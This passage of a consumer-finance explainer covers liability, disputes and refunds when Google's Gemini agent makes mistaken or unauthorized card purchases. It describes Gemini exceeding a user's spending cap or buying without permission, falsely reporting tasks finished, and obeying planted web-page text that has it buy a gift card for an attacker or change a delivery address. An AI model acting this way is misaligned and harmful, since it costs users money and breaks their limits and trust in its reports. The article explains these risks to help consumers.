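| No lost or stolen access device | Within 60 days of the statement | $0 |
| Either situation | More than 60 days after the statement | No limit on transfers made after the 60 days and before the bank is told |

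The 60 days start when the bank sends the first statement showing an unauthorized transfer. To charge the consumer for later transfers, the bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented them. The bank must also extend the deadlines if the consumer had a good reason for the delay, such as a hospital stay. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* says that carelessness can't raise the limits on the consumer's liability. A person who writes their PIN on the card has the same protection as anyone else, so a weak Google password shouldn't reduce it either.

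Under section 1005.11, a bank normally has 10 business days to investigate a reported error. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for many card purchases, if it provisionally puts the money back in the account.

Regulation E has no equivalent to the credit-card rule for goods that weren't accepted or delivered as agreed. If a shop sends the wrong headphones, a debit cardholder has to rely on the shop, the card network's rules or other law. A credit card is therefore safer for a first purchase with Tasks, particularly since a disputed debit payment has already left the account.

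### Does a rule about people apply to Gemini?

The main disagreement is whether the rules for someone who exceeds their permission apply to Gemini. If they do, the cardholder generally has to pay for Gemini's mistaken purchases; otherwise, some of those purchases may count as unauthorized.

In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" in the banks' favor. In its view, a user who gives payment credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting transactions unless the user had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. Goodwin thinks credit cards give consumers somewhat more protection, because cardholders can dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed.

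Other lawyers are less certain. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI tools could "dramatically increase bank liability" under Regulation E. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* identifies a gap in the regulation, which defines a payment as either authorized by the consumer or not. A Gemini user may have authorized a purchase of headphones but not the particular pair bought or its price.

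The wording supports arguments on both sides. A cardholder can argue that Gemini isn't a "person" and that a product with a built-in spending limit is unlike a relative who borrows a card. The bank can answer that Gemini doesn't need to be a person, because the user gave the card to Google, and a company counts as a person under both regulations. The cardholder could reply that they gave Google the card only to store, but that is hard to maintain after asking Gemini to shop with it.

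For debit cards, it is also unclear whether the payment token is an access device. The CFPB definition includes any "means of access" that the consumer can use to start a transfer. A token gives access to the account, but Google uses it and the consumer may never see it. A bank would usually prefer the token to count, because it could then say the user furnished an access device to Google, and it could apply the $50 and $500 limits if a thief stole the token.

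Goodwin's reading seems stronger for ordinary mistakes, because the commentary explicitly makes the consumer bear the loss when a trusted person exceeds their authority. It is less convincing when a criminal has taken control of the agent.

### A $180 charge in four cases

Suppose a user asks Gemini to buy headphones for running, and a $180 charge appears on their card. The table shows what the user might owe the bank if they report the problem promptly and don't keep any item they say they didn't authorize. It leaves out refunds from the shop or Google, and the card networks' voluntary zero-liability policies.

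| Case | Credit card | Debit card | State of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item within the instructions | $180 | $180 | Largely settled |
| Charge above a $150 cap | Probably $180, but no more than $50 if unauthorized | Probably $180, but no more than $50 if unauthorized | Argued |
| Prompt injection | No more than $50 if unauthorized, otherwise $180 | No more than $50 if unauthorized, otherwise $180 | Argued, with a better case on credit |
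| Thief using the account | $0 to $50 | $0 to $50 | Settled that the charge is unauthorized, but the exact amount is argued |

In the first case, the user sets a $200 cap and approves a $180 pair of headphones that later fall off during a run. Gemini had authority to buy them and the shop delivered what it sold, so the user owes the $180 whether the card is credit or debit. The user may be able to return the headphones, depending on the shop's policy. If the shop had sent a different model from the one ordered, a credit cardholder could report a billing error, but Regulation E gives debit cardholders no equivalent right.

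Goodwin expects some buyers to stretch the billing-error rule by claiming they never accepted goods that they simply regret buying. The rule covers a buyer who refuses delivery because the goods don't match the contract, but someone who refuses matching goods out of regret has a much weaker case. Goodwin notes that when such a claim succeeds, the merchant bears the loss in practice.

In the second case, the cap is $150 and Gemini spends $180 without asking. Under the commentary on people who exceed their authority, the user would owe the whole $180. On a credit card, the user's best argument is that Gemini had no actual authority for this purchase and that the bank can't rely on apparent authority if it received the cap. On a debit card, apparent authority is irrelevant, so the user's argument depends on whether they furnished an access device to Google. If Gemini had asked and the user had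 approved the $180 total, the user would in effect have raised the cap and would have little basis for disputing the charge.

In the third case, text planted on a web page causes Gemini to order a $180 gift card for the attacker. Regulation Z's commentary treats a charge as unauthorized if a person obtained the card "or otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. That could cover an attacker who never sees the card. Regulation E's commentary mentions only a person who obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. Here the attacker tricked software that already had the user's permission to pay and never obtained the access device.

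A debit cardholder can still argue that nobody gave the attacker actual authority. The bank would answer that Gemini made the transfer with a card the user had furnished. The bank's argument is stronger if the user approved the order, even without knowing about the planted text. If a fake shop takes the $180 and sends nothing, a credit cardholder can report non-delivery and avoid the argument over authority. If an overpriced pair of headphones arrives and the user keeps it, the charge is hard to call unauthorized because the user has received a benefit.

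In the fourth case, a thief gets into the user's Google Account and has Gemini send the headphones to another address. The thief has no authority and the user gets no benefit, so the charge is unauthorized on either card. A credit cardholder owes at most $50.

How much a debit card user owes depends on whether the thief stole an access device. If the physical card never left the user's wallet and a Google login doesn't count as an access device, the user owes nothing as long as they report the charge within 60 days of the statement. If the login or the token does count, the amount also depends on timing. A user who learns of the break-in on Monday but doesn't tell the bank until Friday would owe $50 if the thief made the purchase on Tuesday. They could owe the full $180 if the purchase happened on Thursday, after the two-business-day reporting window had closed, provided the bank shows that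 a report by Wednesday would have stopped it.

### Statements from regulators, Congress and banks in 2026

Public officials discussed these questions during 2026 but did not settle them. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. Without either, banks have to apply commentary about relatives and co-workers to AI agents as best they can.

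In Congress, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois asked in June whether the law was ready for a payment that "goes off the rails" because an agent did something unauthorized. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, replied that regulators and Congress should consider the question carefully, according to the transcript in the institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that lawmakers returned to AI agents at a hearing on 2 September.

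In an August letter to the House Financial Services Committee, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) wrote that consumer protection law "plainly applies" whether or not a company uses AI. It urged Congress to reject exemptions for the industry and to watch how the law is applied to AI agents. The principle that existing law applies to AI means a bank can't ignore Regulation E because software was involved, but it doesn't establish whether a particular purchase was authorized.

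The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has taken a similar position. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that businesses using AI agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Chargeflow reports that he also thought it was too early for new laws on agents. He was speaking at an event, so his remarks don't give cardholders a new right to a refund.

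On 26 June Kaitlin Asrow, acting superintendent of New York's financial regulator, described the risks of letting agents pay with a consumer's card as unresolved. In *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie predicts that the regulator will hold a company it supervises, such as the card issuer or lender, responsible because it does not supervise merchants. The regulator has proposed no such rule.

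Some banks have started to protect themselves. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are trying to keep AI agents out of customer accounts and that lawyers expect lawsuits. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since 24 November, the bank may block outside AI tools or treat requests made through them as if they came directly from the customer.

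The Wells Fargo terms cover its online and mobile services, so they may not apply when Gemini pays a shop through Google Pay. A bank also cannot use a contract to raise a consumer's liability for an unauthorized debit transfer above the limits in Regulation E. But it could cite such a clause as evidence that the customer authorized the transfer.

### Claims against Google

A cardholder who has to pay the bank may still have a claim against Google. Goodwin considers this the real open question, because the card rules don't decide who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions and the user blames its provider. Courts would have to apply general contract and agency law and the terms the user accepted.

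The hardest disputes would be over details that nobody mentioned. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, while the provider could argue that it followed the instructions. A purchase over the spending cap would be a simpler case because the user had set a specific limit.

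A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That would give providers a reason to make their spending caps reliable, and they can prevent the mistake more easily than a bank can. But this is one official's opinion about who should pay, and a user trying to recover $180 from Google would still have to prove what they told Gemini to do.

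## Google's terms, card network rules and getting a refund

The contract a user accepted when they started using Google's services is another obstacle to getting Google to repay the $180. The card networks' contracts with banks are more useful to the user. Visa and Mastercard require banks to absorb some losses that the law would let them pass on to cardholders, and cardholders can sometimes get money back under the networks' dispute rules when the law gives them no claim against the bank.

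### What users accept in Google's terms

Under Google's US payments terms, dated 4 June 2024, users accept responsibility for all charges made through their Google Account, "including unintended or unauthorized purchases made through Google Pay" (Google, 2024). This appears to be the latest US version, although it is more than two years old and predates Spark. Google has since revised the Google Pay terms for most other countries, and those terms don't contain the clause (Google, 2025). The clause therefore applies in the US, the only country where Tasks is known to offer payments.

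Under both sets of terms, a purchase from an outside shop is "solely between you and the Third Party". Google passes on the payment details and has no further part in the transaction, except that in the US it may display order information. The rule also covers payments made through Google Assistant, its older voice assistant, so Google could argue that it extends to Gemini.

But the rule fits Tasks poorly, because Google wrote it for a service that sends card details after a person has chosen something to buy. In a Tasks purchase, Google's software may also have picked the shop, chosen the headphones and clicked "Buy". A user could argue that the rule covers only what happens after Google sends the payment details, not Gemini's earlier mistakes.

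The terms for autofill, the Chrome feature that enters a saved card into a shop's form, have a similar problem. Google states that it "is not interacting with" the shop's website when someone uses autofill. That is reasonable when a person is operating the browser, but harder to defend when Gemini is.

Google's (2026) general terms, in force since 30 July, limit what a user could recover. Google provides its services "as is", without promising that they are accurate, reliable or able to meet the user's needs. It caps its total liability at $200 or the fees the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. The limit would therefore be $200 for a free user and $239.88 for someone who had paid $19.99 a month for a year. Either amount would cover the $180 headphones, but not a $1,000 laptop.

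Google also excludes indirect losses and lost income. If Gemini bought a 20-watt charger and the user's laptop died during a paid job, the user might recover the price of the charger but not the fee for the job.

These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and they don't cover gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Google accepts liability only for breaking its own terms, so the user would still have to show that it had done so. They would also have to sue in Santa Clara County, California, which would cost most people more than $180.

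Terms written for a particular service override the general ones, so Google could set a different rule for Tasks, but it is unclear whether it has. The web page for Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has headings for Tasks, shopping and terms of service, but a privacy notice mainly explains how a company uses data. A user with a dispute can check Google's help article on purchases for links to any payment terms, and save a dated copy of them.

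Google is blunter with business customers. Its *Gemini Enterprise* terms for the Business Edition make them "solely responsible" for supervising AI agents and for everything the agents do. Those terms don't apply to someone using Tasks at home.

### Why Google's clause does not bind the bank

The clause on unauthorized purchases does not cancel the cardholder's protection against fraud, because it is part of an agreement between the user and Google. The bank has its own agreement with the cardholder, and Google states that "nothing in these Terms modifies" it. If the two conflict, Google's terms govern the user's relationship with Google, and the bank's terms govern the one with the bank.

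Federal law would protect the cardholder even without that sentence. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, prohibits any agreement that waives the rights it gives consumers. Under the Truth in Lending Act, which Regulation Z implements, a cardholder can't owe more than the Act's limit for unauthorized credit card charges.

If a thief gets into a user's Google Account and spends $180 on their credit card, the clause lets Google refuse to repay the money. The bank still has to treat the charge as unauthorized, and by law the user owes it at most $50. The bank would be wrong to cite Google's clause, because agreeing not to hold Google responsible for a theft doesn't give the thief permission to use the card.

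The clause matters more when the bank can argue convincingly that Gemini had authority. The user may then owe the bank the full $180, and Google can cite its terms if the user asks Google to reimburse them.

### Help pages and reimbursement

Google tells people who use Gemini in Android apps or let it operate Chrome that they are responsible for what it does. On the Android page, Google says Gemini might tap the wrong item, order the wrong quantity, buy something without permission, or report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. Planted text might also make it change the delivery address.

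The list could help either side in a dispute. Google could argue that it warned the user about exactly this mistake. The user could answer that Google knew its product might buy things without permission and released it anyway.

In the matching part of its Spark instructions, Google asked users to supervise the agent closely but left out the Android sentence that makes them responsible for its actions. The omission gives a Tasks user some reason to argue that the Android rule doesn't apply to them. But it doesn't commit Google to paying for Gemini's mistakes, and the payments terms still apply.

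For agentic checkout, Google sends users to the merchant for cancellations, returns, late deliveries and wrong items. It does not promise any reimbursement of its own in these terms or help pages. It could still give a goodwill refund, and a user whose spending cap failed has little to lose by asking, as long as they don't miss the deadline for a bank dispute while waiting for an answer.

### Zero-liability policies

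Visa and Mastercard both have a zero liability policy, which removes the $50 that the law would let a bank charge for unauthorized use of a credit card and the higher amounts possible on a debit card. Banks that issue the networks' cards in the United States have to follow it, and many advertise it as their own.

Both networks expect cardholders to take reasonable care of the card and report problems promptly. Both exclude some commercial cards. Visa also excludes anonymous prepaid cards and payments its network didn't process, while Mastercard also excludes unregistered prepaid cards, such as gift cards.

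Visa's policy excludes payments on other networks, so it may not cover every purchase made with a Visa debit card. Most US debit cards work on at least two networks, and the merchant can often choose the cheaper one. The bank may still offer the same protection, and Regulation E applies whichever network carried the payment.

Zero liability covers only unauthorized charges, so it doesn't settle whether Gemini had authority. If Gemini spends $180 despite a $150 cap and the bank accepts that the charge was unauthorized, the policy reduces what the user owes from as much as $50 to nothing. If the bank decides the user is responsible for Gemini's actions, the user still owes $180.

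A bank might also argue that a user who let an AI agent shop unsupervised had not met the requirement to take care with their card. That argument would be weak if the user had set a spending cap and Google had designed Gemini to ask before buying. Even if the bank won, it would be excused only from following the network's policy, and the legal limits on the user's liability would still apply.

### How a chargeback moves the loss

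A refund to the cardholder and a chargeback against the merchant are separate steps. The bank may owe the cardholder a refund even if it can't recover the money from the merchant.

Suppose the user disputes the $180 charge for headphones. The bank often gives them a temporary credit while it investigates. It then chooses a category for the dispute, such as fraud, missing goods or goods that don't match their description, and sends the claim through the card network. The merchant's bank takes the $180 back from the shop and usually charges a fee. If the fee is $20, the shop loses $200, and it may not get the headphones back.

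The shop can accept the loss or send evidence, such as the order page, a delivery record or messages from the customer. If the evidence convinces the cardholder's bank, the shop gets its money back and the bank may reverse the temporary credit. If the banks still disagree, the network can decide the case. The network charges a fee for this, often hundreds of dollars, so a dispute over $180 seldom reaches that stage.

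The category of claim affects who bears the loss. The merchant normally bears it when a claim for missing or misdescribed goods succeeds. The merchant usually bears online fraud losses too, but the loss can move to the cardholder's bank if that bank confirmed the buyer's identity with a check such as 3-D Secure. The kind of payment data Google sends can therefore determine whether the bank or the merchant bears a $180 fraud loss, but it shouldn't affect the user's refund.

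Chargebacks are particularly useful to people who pay by debit card, because Regulation E gives them no claim against the bank when a shop sends the wrong item. The card networks' rules allow chargebacks for missing or misdescribed goods on both debit and credit cards, and banks often have about 120 days to start one. But the rules are a contract among the networks, banks and merchants, so a cardholder usually can't force a bank to file a chargeback. The 120 days also don't extend the shorter legal deadlines for reporting an error.

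A chargeback won't help much if the shop sent what Gemini ordered. The user then has to rely on the shop's returns policy, unless they can show that Gemini had no authority to buy.

### Have the networks changed their rules for agents?

It is unclear whether Visa or Mastercard has changed its zero-liability or chargeback rules for purchases by agents. In public, both have focused on making these payments possible. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reports that Visa has partnered with OpenAI to let agents pay through OpenAI's models. Mastercard and more than two dozen other companies launched Agent Pay for Machines, which lets software buy from other software. A small business's agent could use it to buy a web address and pay for hosting within a budget. Neither example covers who would pay if the agent bought the wrong thing.

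Banks may be less prepared than the networks. Richard Crone, a payments consultant, told American Banker that "Visa is enabling the LLM before they're enabling their banks and the retailers". His point was about competition for customers, but the same gap could affect disputes. A bank employee handling a claim may have forms for stolen cards and missing parcels but none for a purchase where an agent ignored its instructions.

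Until a network creates a category for that problem, the bank must use an existing one. Fraud fits poorly because no criminal was involved, and so does a complaint about the goods if the shop sent what Gemini ordered. A network that registers agents could require their providers to cover purchases above a cap, since it would know which company ran the agent. That rule would help users more in practice than a right to sue Google in California.

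### When a mandate helps and when it hurts

An AP2 mandate could settle some of these disputes quickly. If the mandate records the user's $150 limit and the shop charges $180, the user has evidence that doesn't depend on their memory or a screenshot. The mandate could also help if the user ordered a 65-watt charger and received a 20-watt one, because the signed order would make it hard for the shop to claim that the customer ordered the smaller model.

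The shop can use the same record to defeat a claim. For example, it can show that the user approved a final order for $180 headphones, even if the user had earlier set a $150 cap or never read the order.

A mandate is weaker evidence if Google signed it for the user, because Google has a stake in the outcome if the user blames Gemini. The user could ask for other evidence, such as the time of the approval, the device they used and the screen they saw. A missing approval record would support a user's claim that Gemini never asked, but a technical failure could also explain why the record is missing.

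Many Tasks purchases may not produce a full mandate, and it is unclear whether Google lets users download the records it does have. Taking screenshots at the time of purchase is a sensible precaution for anyone who may need evidence.

Merchants can also use a customer's order history to contest a fraud claim. Under a 2023 Visa rule, they can cite two earlier purchases that the cardholder didn't dispute. Those purchases must be at least 120 days old and match the disputed one in certain details, including the device or internet address. Tasks is new, so none of its payments can be that old before 17 March 2027. But if Gemini works in the user's own Chrome browser, orders the user placed there themselves might match.

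### Fraud and a wrong item are different claims

"I don't recognize this charge" is the wrong dispute reason for a customer who knows that Gemini placed the order, though it may be the easiest to select from the short list that bank apps often offer. The bank will treat the claim as a report of theft, probably cancel the card, and ask the shop for evidence. The shop can then show that the headphones went to the customer's home. The customer loses the dispute, looks dishonest, and may have wasted time they needed for a valid claim.

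| What happened | How to describe it | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the Google Account | Someone else made this purchase without my permission | The goods went to the user's home |
| Gemini exceeded the cap or bought without asking | An AI agent I use placed this order outside the permission I gave it | A record that the user approved the order |
| Planted text manipulated Gemini | Someone appears to have tricked my AI agent into placing this order | No sign of an attack, or the user kept the goods |
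| The shop sent a different item | The goods do not match the order | The order confirmation lists the item that arrived |
| Gemini ordered the wrong item | My agent chose the wrong product, and I want to return it | The shop doesn't accept returns |
| Nothing arrived | The shop has not delivered my order | Proof of delivery to the right address |

A shop that charges twice for one order has made a billing mistake. But if Gemini placed two orders, both charges are correct, and the user needs to cancel or return one of the orders.

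A good description includes the facts that weaken the claim. A user might write, "I asked Gemini to buy running headphones for no more than $150. It bought a $180 pair without asking me. I have not opened the box." If the user approved the purchase but misread the price, they should say so. The bank may then refuse the claim, but the shop might still accept a return.

### Getting a refund, in order

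The steps below are for a mistaken purchase. If a thief may have access to the account, the user should contact the bank immediately, change their Google password and sign out other devices before dealing with the shop.

1. Stop the task. The user should cancel the whole task, not just the browsing. If a schedule placed the order, they should pause that too. In the Spark version, Google put this control under "Schedules" in the task's work panel. They should leave the feature itself on until they have saved the evidence.

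2. Save the evidence. This includes the original request, any later instructions, the cap, the approval request and the answer to it. The user should also save the list of steps Gemini took, the product page, the merchant's email and the receipt in Google Wallet. For purchases made in a chat, Google keeps the order number, total, payment method and delivery status under "My orders", and a Tasks order may appear there as well. Screenshots are safer than a shared chat. On its Android page, Google warns that sharing a chat creates a public link that anyone who has it can open, and a shopping chat may contain an address or details from the user's email.

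3. Contact the merchant. An order that hasn't shipped is the easiest to cancel, so this shouldn't wait until the parcel arrives. The user should give the order number, ask for a cancellation or return, and get the answer in writing. They should leave the item unopened if they can. A return may not bring back the full price. If a shop deducts a 15% restocking fee from a $25 charger and the customer pays $6 for postage, they recover $15.25. If the shop asks for the last four digits of the card, the number on the receipt may belong to the payment token instead.

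4. Dispute the charge with the card issuer. This is the next step if the merchant refuses, doesn't reply or fails to send a promised refund. The user shouldn't wait so long that they miss the legal deadline, which usually runs from the statement and not from the merchant's last email. They should use the bank's official dispute form or address, explain Gemini's role and attach the evidence. A credit cardholder should keep paying the undisputed part of the bill. If the shop refunds the money later, they need to tell the bank, because two refunds for one purchase could lead to a new charge.

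5. Remove the card from Google Pay if Gemini might use it again. When more purchases seem likely, this should come first. Removing the card doesn't reverse the charge or cancel a subscription. Google warns that a merchant may still be able to charge a virtual card number it has saved, even after the user turns the number off in Google Pay. The user should cancel the subscription with the shop, delete any card saved there, and ask the bank to block further charges if the shop keeps billing. They should also tell the bank in writing that Gemini no longer has permission to use the card.

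If the bank refuses the claim, the user can ask for its reasons and the documents it relied on. The merchant's evidence may show that the bank put the dispute in the wrong category, or that the merchant answered a complaint the user never made. The user can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards complaints to the bank for a response, and to Google at the same time. The complaint to Google should name the cap or confirmation that failed and ask for a specific amount, since a general complaint that Gemini chose badly gives Google little reason to pay.
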